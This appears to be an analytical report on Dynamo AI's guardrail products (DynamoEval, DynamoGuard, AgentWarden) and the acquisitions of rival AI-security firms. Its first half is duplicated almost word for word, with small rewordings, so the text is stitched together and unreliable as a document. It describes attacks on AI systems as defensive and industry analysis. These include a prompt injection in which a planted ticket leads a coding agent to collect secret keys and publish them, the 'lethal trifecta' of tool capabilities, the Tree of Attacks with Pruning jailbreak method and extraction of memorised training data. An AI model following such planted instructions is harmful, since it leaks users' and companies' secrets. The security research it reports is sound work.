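# Dynamo AI and its competitors in the enterprise AI guardrails market

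## What Dynamo AI sells and how its products work

Dynamo AI is a San Francisco company that sells software for testing AI systems, filtering their inputs and outputs, and limiting what AI agents may do. It sells mainly to banks, other large companies and public bodies. Its industry is young and grew as companies began giving their staff and customers access to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Larger security firms now own several of its early rivals.

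A company that deploys a language model risks harm to itself, such as a data leak, a legal penalty, a wrong answer to a customer or a lost reputation. The industry calls this enterprise risk. Fortune (2024), reporting on the rival firm Lakera, described the fear that hackers will trick a company's AI into revealing corporate or customer data. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes projects that stall after a successful trial because nobody can tell the legal and security departments whether the system is safe to deploy. Dynamo AI sells to companies with either concern, so its products generate documentation as well as providing protection.

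Red-teaming means deliberately testing an AI system with hostile or difficult inputs to find its failures, before or after release. A guardrail is software that inspects a running AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block, change or flag them. An AI governance platform records a company's AI systems, assigns risks and controls to them, and keeps evidence for auditors and regulators. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, databases or code, as well as producing text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. A chatbot that follows these instructions produces bad text, but an agent may also take a harmful action, such as emailing a customer file to a stranger.

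### From federated learning to guardrails

Dynamo AI began as the last chapter of a doctoral thesis. *DynamoFL* (2022), a profile from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes how Vaikkunth Mugunthan was studying the theory of privacy when a summer internship at JPMorgan introduced him to federated learning. Instead of gathering all its data in one place, a company using federated learning sends the model to each place that holds data, trains it there, and collects only the updated model. A bank could use this method to train a chatbot on client records in several countries without moving the records across a border. Mugunthan and Christian Lau, another MIT doctoral student, founded the company as DynamoFL (FL for federated learning) in 2021, and it joined the Winter 2022 batch of the start-up programme Y Combinator.

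DynamoFL (2023) announced a $15.1 million Series A round in August 2023, co-led by the venture firms Canapi Ventures and Nexus Venture Partners. This brought its total funding to $19.3 million, including a $4.2 million seed round. (Samsung Next, a seed investor, gives the seed round as $4.1 million in *Why we invested in DynamoFL, a federated learning platform for AI*.) There is no public sign of a newer round or a sale as of early December 2026, and Simplify's *Dynamo AI*, a profile on a jobs site, still dates the last priced round to August 2023. The company has also stayed small. It had 45 employees in mid-2024, and its current Y Combinator directory entry, *Dynamo AI*, lists a team of 40. Three years is a long gap between rounds in such a busy field, but without revenue figures it is hard to know whether the company could not raise money or did not need to.

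The company moved away from federated learning in late 2023 and early 2024, but its new products grew out of its earlier work. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and the 2023 funding announcement described how the company's researchers had extracted personal information, including details about executives and private contract values, from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. *DynamoFL Evolves to Dynamo AI* (Mugunthan, 2024) adds that customers of the federated product already needed tests for this sort of leak. Federated learning leaves training data where it is stored, but this offers little protection if an outsider can reconstruct the data from the finished model, and regulators wanted evidence that outsiders could not. The company had therefore been building attack tests for its own product before it sold them for use on other models. It took the name Dynamo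 AI in April 2024.

### DynamoEval: tests and audit documents

A customer would normally start with DynamoEval, which runs automated red-teaming against a system before launch. Mugunthan counts more than 20 privacy evaluations and security assessments, plus tests for hallucination (fluent but false or unsupported answers). Like the GPT-3 demonstration, the privacy tests send prompts that might draw out memorised records and examine the responses. The security tests include jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to bypass a model's safety rules.

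DynamoEval also automatically turns its test results into the documents that regulatory and risk audits require, according to Dynamo AI's *Getting Started with DynamoAI*. These documents map the findings to lists that security staff already use, such as the OWASP Top 10, which ranks common weaknesses, and MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems. Dynamo AI says on its page for government buyers that each finding traces back to a specific test and that customers can repeat the tests as a system changes.

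For a project stuck in legal review, the document recording the test results may matter more than the test itself. It covers only one version of a system and one set of attacks, so a clean result is little evidence of how the system would handle an attack outside that set.

In 2024 the company also sold DynamoEnhance, a product for fixing the problems its tests found. Its methods included removing personal details from data and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training so that no single person's record leaves a recoverable trace. The current documentation lists only DynamoEval, DynamoGuard and AgentWarden, so repair seems to have declined as a separate line of business.

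### DynamoGuard: from a written policy to a detector

DynamoGuard stays in place after launch. It turns a policy in plain language into a guardrail, and the company's guardrails for the EU's AI Act are a convenient example. Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI outright, from 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ahead of that date Dynamo AI released guardrails for text-based systems that cover five practices:

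| Practice | What the guardrail checks |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive language | Outputs |
| Social scoring | Inputs and outputs |
| Assessing a person's risk of committing a crime | Inputs and outputs |
| Biometric inference or categorisation | Inputs and outputs |
| Emotion recognition | Outputs |

The split makes sense. A user can ask for a social score, so it is useful to detect the request as well as the answer. Manipulation is something the system does to the user, so it appears only in the system's output.

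Lin (2024), in *DynamoGuard*, describes how the product builds such a detector. (Eric Lin is the company's vice president for applied AI.) Here are the steps for a rule against social scoring, with invented examples:

1. Compliance staff type or paste in the policy: the assistant must not rate people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour.
2. DynamoGuard generates sample conversations that break the rule in less obvious ways. In one, a landlord might ask the assistant to rank applicants by the tone of their social media posts.
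3. Compliance staff edit the samples or reject them. If the software has labelled a plain request for an applicant's rent arrears as a violation, a reviewer can throw it out.
4. DynamoGuard fine-tunes a small model on the samples, which means that it continues the training of an existing model until it can recognise violations of this policy.
5. The small model checks the traffic to and from the company's main AI system and flags violations. Depending on the settings, the software can then block the message, redact part of it, warn the user or pass the case to a person.
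6. Staff follow the results on a dashboard and keep adjusting.

The result is a specialised detector, a model that only recognises forbidden content, rather than a general-purpose language model prompted to judge it. Customers can use the Article 5 guardrails as they are or adapt them, so Dynamo AI has presumably written the policy and trained the detector for these itself.

The second step is the weak point. *BARRED* (2026), a paper on training detectors for custom policies, warns that language models simply asked for examples produce mostly typical ones. A detector trained on them may recognise the landlord but miss a sports club that does much the same thing in different words. Human review is of limited help, because a reviewer can remove a bad example far more easily than notice a missing one. Lin also mentions only samples that break the policy. A detector also needs examples that come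 close to breaking the policy but are acceptable, or its false positive rate, the share of acceptable interactions it wrongly flags, will rise.

Another way to build a custom guardrail is to train one model to read any policy at the moment of use. *DynaGuard* (2025) does this with a training set of 40,000 custom policies. Despite its name, it is unrelated to Dynamo AI. UMIACS (2025), a computing institute at the University of Maryland, presents it as joint work with the bank Capital One. In the same piece, Bayan Bruss of Capital One says the approach is appealing because policies change and nobody wants to retrain a model each time. *BARRED* argues that such models are less accurate than ones trained for a single task, and that they have to be larger and therefore slower, but it is not a neutral source because its own method trains for a single policy. I guess that Dynamo AI's approach is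 better suited to rules that mostly stay the same, like Article 5, than to rules that a department rewrites every month.

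## What Dynamo AI sells and how its products work

Dynamo AI is a San Francisco company that sells software for testing AI systems, filtering their inputs and outputs, and limiting what AI agents may do. It sells mainly to banks, other large companies and public bodies. Its industry is young and grew as companies began giving their staff and customers access to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Larger security firms now own several of Dynamo AI's early rivals.

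A company that deploys a language model takes on enterprise risk, the risk of harm to the company itself, such as a data leak, a legal penalty, a wrong answer to a customer or damage to its reputation. Fortune (2024), reporting on the rival firm Lakera, described the fear that hackers will trick a company's AI into revealing corporate or customer data. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), describes projects that stall after a successful trial because nobody can say whether they are safe to deploy. Dynamo AI sells to companies with both concerns, so its products generate documentation as well as provide protection.

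Red-teaming means testing an AI system with hostile or difficult inputs to find its failures, before or after release. A guardrail is software that inspects a system's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs, and can block, change or flag them. An AI governance platform records a company's AI systems, assigns risks and controls to them, and keeps evidence for auditors and regulators. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, databases or code, as well as producing text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, to make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. A chatbot that follows such instructions produces bad text, but an agent may also take harmful actions, such as emailing a customer file to a stranger.

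### From federated learning to guardrails

Dynamo AI began as the last chapter of a doctoral thesis. *DynamoFL* (2022), a profile from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes how Vaikkunth Mugunthan was studying the theory of privacy when a summer internship at JPMorgan introduced him to federated learning. Ordinary training gathers all of a company's data in one place, whereas federated learning sends the model to each place that holds data, trains it there, and sends back only the updated model. A bank could train a chatbot on client records in several countries without moving the records across a border. Mugunthan and Christian Lau, an MIT colleague, founded the company in 2021 as DynamoFL, with "FL" standing for federated learning. It joined the start-up programme Y Combinator in its Winter 2022 batch.

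DynamoFL (2023) announced a $15.1 million Series A round in August 2023, co-led by the venture firms Canapi Ventures and Nexus Venture Partners. A $4.2 million seed round brought the total to $19.3 million, though Samsung Next's *Why we invested in DynamoFL, a federated learning platform for AI*, by one of the seed investors, gives the seed round as $4.1 million. There is no public sign of a newer round or a sale as of early December 2026, and Simplify's *Dynamo AI*, a profile on a jobs site, still dates the last priced round to August 2023. The company has stayed small, with 45 employees in mid-2024 and a team of 40 listed in Y Combinator's *Dynamo AI*, a directory entry. Three years is a long gap between rounds in a field this busy, but without revenue figures it is hard to know whether the company could not raise money or did not need to.

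The company moved away from federated learning in late 2023 and early 2024, but its new products grew out of its earlier work. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and the 2023 funding announcement described how the company's researchers had extracted personal information, including details about executives and private contract values, from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Mugunthan (2024) adds in *DynamoFL Evolves to Dynamo AI* that the federated product already needed tests for such leaks. Keeping data on its owner's systems is of little use if an outsider can reconstruct it from the finished model, and the company had to be able to show regulators its defences. It was therefore building attack tests for its own product before it sold them for use on other companies' products. It took the name Dynamo AI in April 2024.

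### DynamoEval: tests and audit documents

A customer would normally start with DynamoEval, which runs automated red-teaming against a system before launch. Mugunthan says it has more than 20 tests, covering privacy, security and hallucination (fluent but false or unsupported answers). Like the GPT-3 demonstration, the privacy tests send prompts that might draw out memorised records, then check the output. The security tests include jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules.

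DynamoEval also automatically produces the documents that regulatory and risk audits require, according to Dynamo AI's *Getting Started with DynamoAI*. These documents map the test findings to lists that security staff already use, such as the OWASP Top 10 (a ranking of common weaknesses) and MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). On its page for government buyers, Dynamo AI says customers can trace each finding to a specific test and repeat the tests as a system changes.

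The document may matter more than the test for a project stuck in legal review. But it only records how one version of a system performed against one set of attacks, so a clean result is weak evidence that the system would withstand other attacks.

In 2024 the company also sold DynamoEnhance, which fixed problems found in testing. Its methods included removing personal details from data and differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise during training so that no single person's record leaves a recoverable trace. The current documentation lists only DynamoEval, DynamoGuard and AgentWarden, so the company seems to have moved away from selling fixes as a separate product.

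### DynamoGuard: from a written policy to a detector

DynamoGuard stays in place after launch. It turns a policy in plain language into a guardrail, and the company's guardrails for the EU's AI Act are a convenient example. Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI outright from 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ahead of that date Dynamo AI released guardrails for text-based systems that cover five practices:

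| Practice | What the guardrail checks |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive language | Outputs |
| Social scoring | Inputs and outputs |
| Assessing a person's risk of committing a crime | Inputs and outputs |
| Biometric inference or categorisation | Inputs and outputs |
| Emotion recognition | Outputs |

A user can ask for a social score, so it helps to catch the request as well as the answer. When the system manipulates a user, the manipulation appears only in the system's output.

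Lin (2024), in *DynamoGuard*, describes how the product builds a detector. (Eric Lin is the company's vice president for applied AI.) These are the steps for a rule against social scoring, with invented examples:

1. Compliance staff type or paste in the policy: the assistant must not rate people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour.
2. DynamoGuard generates sample conversations that break the rule in less obvious ways. In one, a landlord might ask the assistant to rank applicants by the tone of their social media posts.
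3. Compliance staff edit the samples or reject them. If the software has offered a plain request for an applicant's rent arrears as a violation, a reviewer can throw it out.
4. DynamoGuard fine-tunes a small model on the samples, which means that it continues the training of an existing model until it can recognise violations of this policy.
5. The small model checks the traffic to and from the company's main AI system and flags violations. Depending on the settings, the software can then block the message, redact part of it, warn the user or pass the case to a person.
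6. Staff follow the results on a dashboard and keep adjusting.

The result is a specialised detector, a model that only recognises forbidden content, rather than a general-purpose language model prompted to judge it. Customers can use the Article 5 guardrails as they are or adapt them, so Dynamo AI has presumably written the policy and trained the detector for these itself.

The generated samples are the weak point. *BARRED* (2026), a paper on training detectors for custom policies, warns that language models simply asked for examples produce ones that cluster around the typical case. A detector trained on them may recognise the landlord but miss a sports club that does much the same thing in different words. Human review is of limited help, because a reviewer can remove a bad example far more easily than notice a missing one. Lin also mentions only samples that break the policy. A detector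 needs acceptable near-misses too, or its false positive rate, the share of acceptable interactions it wrongly flags, will rise.

Another way to build a custom guardrail is to train one model that can read any policy at the time of use. *DynaGuard* (2025) does this with a dataset of 40,000 made-to-order policies. Despite the name, it is not a Dynamo AI product. UMIACS (2025), a computing institute at the University of Maryland, presents it as joint work with the bank Capital One. In the same piece, Bayan Bruss of Capital One says that policies change and nobody wants to retrain a model each time. *BARRED* argues that such models are less accurate than ones trained for a single task, and slower because they have to be larger. Its own method trains a model for a single policy, so the comparison is not neutral. If both claims are roughly right, Dynamo AI's approach is better suited to a statute,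 which rarely changes, than to internal rules that a department rewrites every month.

Article 5 of the Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools. A filter that is given the text "the speaker sounds frustrated" often cannot determine whether the speaker is an employee or a customer, which may decide whether the ban applies. Better training would not remove this limit. The guardrail can support a compliance programme, but somebody still has to decide what the system is for.

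Lin's performance figures deserve some caution. He reports that LlamaGuard, a free detector from Meta, missed 86% of the prompt injections in two public datasets, and that DynamoGuard is two to three times as good as leading language models at detecting such violations. But Meta designed LlamaGuard to classify harmful content, so prompt injection was an odd test for it. A filter can also catch every attack by flagging every prompt, so the detection figures are hard to judge without a false positive rate, which Lin doesn't give.

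Installing DynamoGuard looks fairly simple from Dynamo AI's instructions, which tell customers to replace the address of their AI model with DynamoGuard's so that all traffic passes through the filter. The software can run on a customer's own servers or on individual devices, and a browser extension covers staff who use Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT's website. DynamoGuard supports custom policies and has ready-made filters for personal data, toxic language, jailbreaks and hallucinations. MIT CSAIL's *Dynamo AI* (2024) reports that several financial institutions run internal chatbots for portfolio managers and use guardrails to control which kinds of analysis managers at different levels can obtain.

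### AgentWarden: combinations of tools

AI systems that can act, called agents, need more than text filtering. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. An MCP server for GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, might offer one tool that reads a bug report and another that posts a comment, each harmless on its own.

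AgentWarden, which Dynamo AI launched in November 2025, looks for harmful combinations of tool capabilities. It tags every tool by whether it can take in untrusted content, read private data or communicate externally. Security specialists call these three capabilities the "lethal trifecta" because together they are enough to steal data. *Introducing the First of Dynamo AgentWarden’s Capabilities for Agentic AI Security* (Lin, 2025) describes an attack on a coding agent that handles customer tickets. An attacker files a ticket with instructions hidden in it. The agent fetches the ticket through GitHub's MCP server, follows the instructions, collects secret keys from the programmer's computer, and publishes them through the same server. Lin says Dynamo AI's team carried out this attack with the coding tool Cursor in under two hours in September 2025, after GitHub and Cursor had said they had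 fixed the problem.

The product then recommends removing risky tools that the agent does not use. It can allow each call to the remaining tools, refuse it or hold it for human approval. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, distinguishes checking tools before they run from controlling them while they run, and lists several scanners, including Cisco's, that only check tools beforehand. Dynamo AI says AgentWarden does both.

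Dynamo AI has published figures for one case, a Cursor-based coding agent with access to six MCP servers (GitLab, Atlassian, GitHub, Playwright, Notion and a local file system) that together exposed 154 tools. AgentWarden found over 1 million distinct attack paths for stealing data. Dynamo AI reported that applying its product removed 97% of the "attack surface".

The company does not explain how it counts paths, but the obvious method fits. Suppose that a path is one tool from each of the three classes. The number of paths is then the product of the class sizes:

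$$N = U \times P \times E$$

Here $U$ is the number of tools that take in untrusted content, $P$ the number that read private data and $E$ the number that communicate externally. If every tool belonged to just one class, 154 tools could form at most 51 × 51 × 52, or about 135,000, paths. A figure above 1 million therefore requires some tools to belong to more than one class. This is plausible, since a tool that reads GitHub discussions may well take in both strangers' comments and private code. Three overlapping classes of 100 tools each would give 1 million paths.

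The 97% probably refers to paths as well. If it referred to tools, the agent would have been left with about five out of 154, and could hardly have done its job. The class sizes below are illustrative, since Dynamo AI has not published the real ones:

| Untrusted content | Private data | External communication | Paths | Paths removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 | – |
| 31 | 31 | 31 | 29,791 | 97% |
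| 100 | 100 | 3 | 30,000 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99.9999% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The percentage of paths removed overstates the reduction in risk because the class sizes multiply. Cutting each class by about two thirds removes 97% of the paths but leaves some 30,000, and an attacker needs only one. In the row with a single path left, the agent can still read a poisoned ticket, open a secret file and send it out, which is the whole attack that Lin describes. Only emptying a class closes every path, but a coding agent that can't read outside content, can't see private code or can't send anything out would be of little use.

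Removing unused tools is still a good idea, because users lose almost nothing and a prompt injection can steer an agent to a tool that nobody normally uses. But the tools people do use remain, so the rest of the protection depends on controlling individual calls. For these controls, Dynamo AI reports "100% workflow policy coverage", which seems to mean that every workflow had at least one rule applied to it. The company does not report what share of attacks the rules stopped.

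### Customers and the Army contract

Most public information about Dynamo AI's customers comes from the company itself. The 2024 MIT CSAIL profile, which draws on interviews with Mugunthan and a colleague, names Lenovo, Qualcomm and the Japanese car-parts maker Aisin. Dynamo AI's website carries endorsements from Experian, Lenovo and Intel. Experian's vice president of engineering writes as a user, about deploying systems with Dynamo AI's protection. The Lenovo and Intel statements describe what the product can do for other businesses, and read more like sales partners' endorsements. Dynamo AI's *Resources* page also announces a partnership with Itochu Techno-Solutions, a Japanese IT company, to serve financial institutions. None of these companies is a bank, though Dynamo AI lists financial services first when describing its market. Dynamo AI (2026) refers to "leading Fortune 500 companies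 and public sector organizations" without naming them.

One named public-sector customer is the US Army. Dynamo AI (2025) announced in December 2025 that the Army had awarded it a contract for automated AI risk management under the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. The company is to develop evaluations of AI models, guardrails for the Army's own uses, and automated stress tests for data leaks, jailbreaks and hallucinations. The award is "Direct to Phase II", so the company skipped the usual feasibility study and went straight to development. The announcement doesn't include the contract's value, and these details are the company's own account. Because such an award pays for research and development, it shows that the Army was interested enough to fund a toolkit but doesn't show that soldiers rely on one.

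## Competing vendors and the companies that bought them

Four of Dynamo AI's five best-known rivals now belong to other companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. Palo Alto Networks and Check Point, both large security firms, bought Protect AI and Lakera respectively in 2025. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI in September 2026. The fifth, Credo AI, still appears to be independent.

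| Company | Main products | Main users | Owner, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo AI | Tests, guardrails built from a customer's own policies, limits on agents | Compliance and security staff at banks, other large companies and public bodies | Independent |
| Robust Intelligence | Automated red-teaming and an "AI firewall", now in Cisco AI Defense | Corporate security teams | Cisco |
| Protect AI | Scanning of model files, red-teaming and runtime protection, now in Prisma AIRS | Corporate security teams | Palo Alto Networks |
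| Lakera | Detection of prompt injection | Developers and security teams | Check Point |
| Credo AI | Registry of AI systems, approvals, risk scores | Governance and compliance staff | Independent |
| Guardrails AI | Open-source checks on inputs and outputs, simulated users | Developers | Harvey |

### How the five compare with Dynamo AI

Robust Intelligence is probably the closest match to Dynamo AI, since it sold both tests and a filter. One of its published attack methods, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, is an example of automated red-teaming. An attacking model writes several versions of a harmful request, a second model throws out the unpromising ones, and the rest go to the target. The next round starts from the most successful versions. Cisco says the method could jailbreak models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 in minutes, and that Robust Intelligence's work is now at the core of AI Defense,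 its security product for AI. Dynamo AI puts more emphasis on rules that customers write themselves, such as a bank's ban on personal investment advice.

Protect AI's scanners check downloaded model files before anyone opens them, because some can run malicious code when opened. None of Dynamo AI's three current products is built for this risk. The two companies do compete in red-teaming and runtime protection, which Palo Alto Networks now sells within Prisma AIRS, along with model scanning and security for agents.

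Lakera's main product, Lakera Guard, overlaps with DynamoGuard's ready-made filters. A developer sends each prompt to Lakera's cloud service and gets a verdict back. Cankurt points out in *LLM Guard*, an entry in a directory of security tools, that every prompt therefore leaves the customer's network. That could rule out Lakera Guard for a bank that must keep client data on its own machines, where DynamoGuard can run.

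Credo AI sells an AI governance platform that keeps the usual records and risk scores, routes new projects through approval, and looks for AI tools that staff use without permission. In 2026 it added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to help customers prepare for independent audits. It also has a different audience from Dynamo AI, and aimed *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, an October event held with Microsoft, at senior governance staff. Credo AI mostly organises evidence for auditors, while Dynamo AI's DynamoEval creates some of it by running tests, so a bank could sensibly buy both.

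Guardrails AI started with tools for programmers. According to AppSec Santa's *Guardrails AI*, the company's free framework lets developers combine small checks, called validators, for problems such as toxic language, leaked personal data and hallucination. The company also built Snowglobe, which tests agents with simulated users before real people use them. DynamoGuard does a similar job for compliance staff who can write a policy but not code.

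Unlike Lakera, Dynamo AI can run on a customer's own machines, but so can several free tools. Fewer products seem to match its combination of local deployment, detectors built from plain-language policies, and test records formatted for auditors.

### The acquisitions and their prices

*Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an autumn 2025 review by the research firm Forrester, lists eight purchases by security vendors for a total of about $2.5 billion. Most of the prices are reported figures, and the one for Robust Intelligence is an estimate.

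Protect AI's price is more certain because Palo Alto Networks had to account for it. Palo Alto Networks (2025) reports a total of $634.5 million in its annual report, slightly below the $650 million in Forrester's list. Cash made up $607.4 million, and the rest was share awards for Protect AI's staff. Palo Alto Networks issued $106.5 million of these awards but counted only $27.1 million towards the price, because the other $79.4 million is for work after the sale. This fits Forrester's view that buyers wanted the people as well as the products. The $79.4 million alone is about four times what Dynamo AI has raised in its announced rounds.

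| Date | Buyer | Company bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million (estimated) |
| 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million (reported) |
| July 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $634.5 million (company filing) |
| 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million (reported) |
| 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million (reported) |
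| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million (reported) |
| 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million (reported) |
| 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million (reported) |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Undisclosed |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | – |
| August 2026 | Fortinet | Virtue AI | – |
| September 2026 | Harvey | Guardrails AI | Undisclosed |
| September 2026 | Beacon | Haize Labs | – |
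| October 2026 | Collibra | trail ML | – |
| November 2026 (announced) | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | $400 million (reported) |
| November 2026 (announced) | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million (reported) |

In 2026 the security vendors turned their attention to agents. *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey, whose software enforces rules on the traffic between agents and the models and tools they use. DynamoGuard occupies much the same position. Check Point made three smaller purchases early in the year: Cyata, Cyclops and Rotate.

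Buyers also came from outside the security industry. Anaconda, which distributes Python software to data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI for its security and compliance tools, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). The firewall maker Fortinet, a more conventional buyer, bought Virtue AI the same month, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). Credo AI's part of the market has begun to consolidate too. Collibra, a data-governance company, bought trail ML, a German start-up that automates compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to Stan's *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (2026).

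CrowdStrike's November deals are the most direct challenge to Dynamo AI. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike did not disclose what it was paying; the prices come from the Wall Street Journal. Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents, ranks the problems it finds, and maps them to standards such as the OWASP Top 10. Fiddler traces an agent's decisions and keeps records for audits. According to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026), Fiddler also filters harmful prompts and outputs with its own models, which the company says add less than 80 milliseconds per request.

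The combined products would be similar to DynamoEval plus DynamoGuard, and many large businesses already run CrowdStrike's software. CrowdStrike expects to complete both deals in its financial quarter ending in January 2027, so the products will take some time to merge.

### AI developers, cloud providers and free tools

AI developers have also made acquisitions. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would acquire Promptfoo, which tests language models and agents by simulating prompt injections, jailbreaks and data leaks. Curry reports that OpenAI will merge Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI applications. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) covers the purchase of Opaque, whose technology lets an AI system use sensitive data while the hardware keeps that data protected. Protecting sensitive data is closer to Dynamo AI's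 original business, federated learning, than to guardrails.

Microsoft has released seven free, open-source packages for controlling AI agents, described in its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*. The central package checks each action against written rules before the agent takes it. For example, if a rule forbids payments above $1,000 without approval, the software can hold a $5,000 payment regardless of the agent's reasoning. Microsoft says 99% of these checks take under a tenth of a millisecond. Another package maps a company's controls to the AI Act, the US health-privacy law HIPAA and other frameworks, and collects evidence of compliance.

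The toolkit competes most directly with AgentWarden. It is less of a threat to DynamoGuard, because fixed rules work best on things a computer can read directly, such as a tool's name, an email's recipient or a payment's size. Whether a paragraph manipulates its reader depends on its meaning, which takes a model to judge. The toolkit does include a classifier that tries to detect when someone has hijacked an agent's goals, but that is a narrower task than enforcing whatever policy a compliance department has written. Microsoft says the toolkit addresses all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents. It has a feature for each, but Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks those features stop.

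NVIDIA offers another free library, NeMo Guardrails, which lets developers write rules for how a conversation may go. The big cloud providers also sell content filters, such as Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. A company that only wants to catch toxic language or credit card numbers therefore has little reason to pay a specialist.

### Wider reach or fewer choices

The acquirers argue that their advantage is distribution. Palo Alto Networks counts almost all of the Fortune 100 and most of the world's 2,000 largest companies as customers, and no start-up could reach them all as quickly. Forrester tells security chiefs that AI protection is coming to platforms they already use, so they will not have to assemble it from separate products. It also sees reasons for small vendors to sell early, including tight security budgets and the cost of meeting each country's rules on where data and staff must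 be located.

A vendor that can reach a customer does not necessarily protect it, though. A company with a Palo Alto firewall may never turn on the AI features, or may have to pay extra for them. Forrester tells customers to ask whether their vendors will bundle the new tools or sell them separately, and warns that integration takes time. The number of customers using each product before and after its acquisition would be a better measure than the buyer's reach, but the buyers have not published those figures.

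The distribution argument also fails when the buyer wants the tool mainly for its own use. In the clearest case, Harvey (2026) announced that Guardrails AI's founders and staff would join its product and engineering teams and work on making its legal agents reliable. Harvey has more than 3,000 customer organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, but those customers get better legal software, and a hospital that wanted help from Guardrails AI's team would now have to look elsewhere. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reports that Beacon will likewise use the work of Haize Labs, a red-teaming start-up, across 45 software companies.

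The best evidence for the pessimistic view is what happened to LLM Guard, Protect AI's free guardrail. It had 15 scanners for inputs and 20 for outputs, and ran entirely on the user's own machines. Cankurt reports that its developers have archived it and no longer maintain its detection models. Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, dates the archiving to 9 July 2026, almost a year after the sale closed. (Grepture, which published the post, sells a replacement.) The code still works, but its original developers will not retrain its detectors as attacks change or update it to recognise new kinds of password and access key.

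The sale may not be the whole explanation, since LLM Guard's last release came out in May 2025, two months before the deal closed. But by Curry's figures, Protect AI accounted for only about 2% of the $29 billion Palo Alto Networks spent on three companies in the same year, so its free tool was never likely to be a priority.

Guardrails AI's tools have done better so far. Before the sale, Guardrails AI set 6 August 2026 as the shutdown date for the servers that ran some validators for users, who now have to run those models themselves. It also moved the validators from its private registry to PyPI, the public index of Python software, where developers can install them without an account. These changes make the tools less convenient but also less dependent on the company's survival. Harvey says developers download the framework more than 250,000 times a month, but has not said whether it will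 keep maintaining the framework. Cankurt's directory entry, updated six weeks after the sale, still recommends Guardrails AI to people leaving LLM Guard, so some teams may be moving from one acquired tool to another.

Open licences reduce the damage. PyPI hosts what appears to be a community continuation of LLM Guard that supports newer versions of Python and adds a scanner for threats to agents. However, volunteers may not be able to keep a security tool up to date for years.

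There is less evidence about how acquisition affected published research. Robust Intelligence's papers covered jailbreaking, the extraction of training data, and how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Cisco still promotes this work, has a research group called Foundation AI that builds on it, and has released a scanner for MCP tools. Cisco seems to let its researchers share their work, but this doesn't show whether the team publishes as much as it would have as an independent company.

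The worry about independent testing seems stronger for Promptfoo than for the security vendors. A company might use Promptfoo to choose between a model from OpenAI and one from a competitor, and OpenAI will now own the tool used for that comparison. There is no evidence that OpenAI has biased the tool, but a cautious customer would want to repeat the comparison with another one. Security vendors have a milder conflict of interest because they sell both guardrails and the tests meant to challenge them. Dynamo AI also sells both, so its independent ownership does not remove this conflict.

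The table of deals is somewhat reassuring about dependence on a few suppliers, since fourteen buyers made the 16 purchases and new companies keep arriving. *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies* (Gillin, 2026) covers one that is very close to Dynamo AI's niche. But a customer whose firewalls, laptops and cloud security already come from one vendor will tend to take that vendor's guardrails too, and each addition makes leaving harder. Christian Lau of Dynamo AI has warned about such concentration. Even Microsoft writes that agent governance is "too important to be controlled by any single vendor", and it hopes to hand its toolkit to an independent foundation.

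### What an independent can still sell

Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects much of the market to be absorbed into larger products. He says in an interview, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), that scanning model files will become a feature of other software and that standalone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time". Those were the specialities of Protect AI and Lakera, so part of what he forecasts has already happened. He expects the surviving category to be software that decides what an agent may do, and on whose behalf, while the agent is running.

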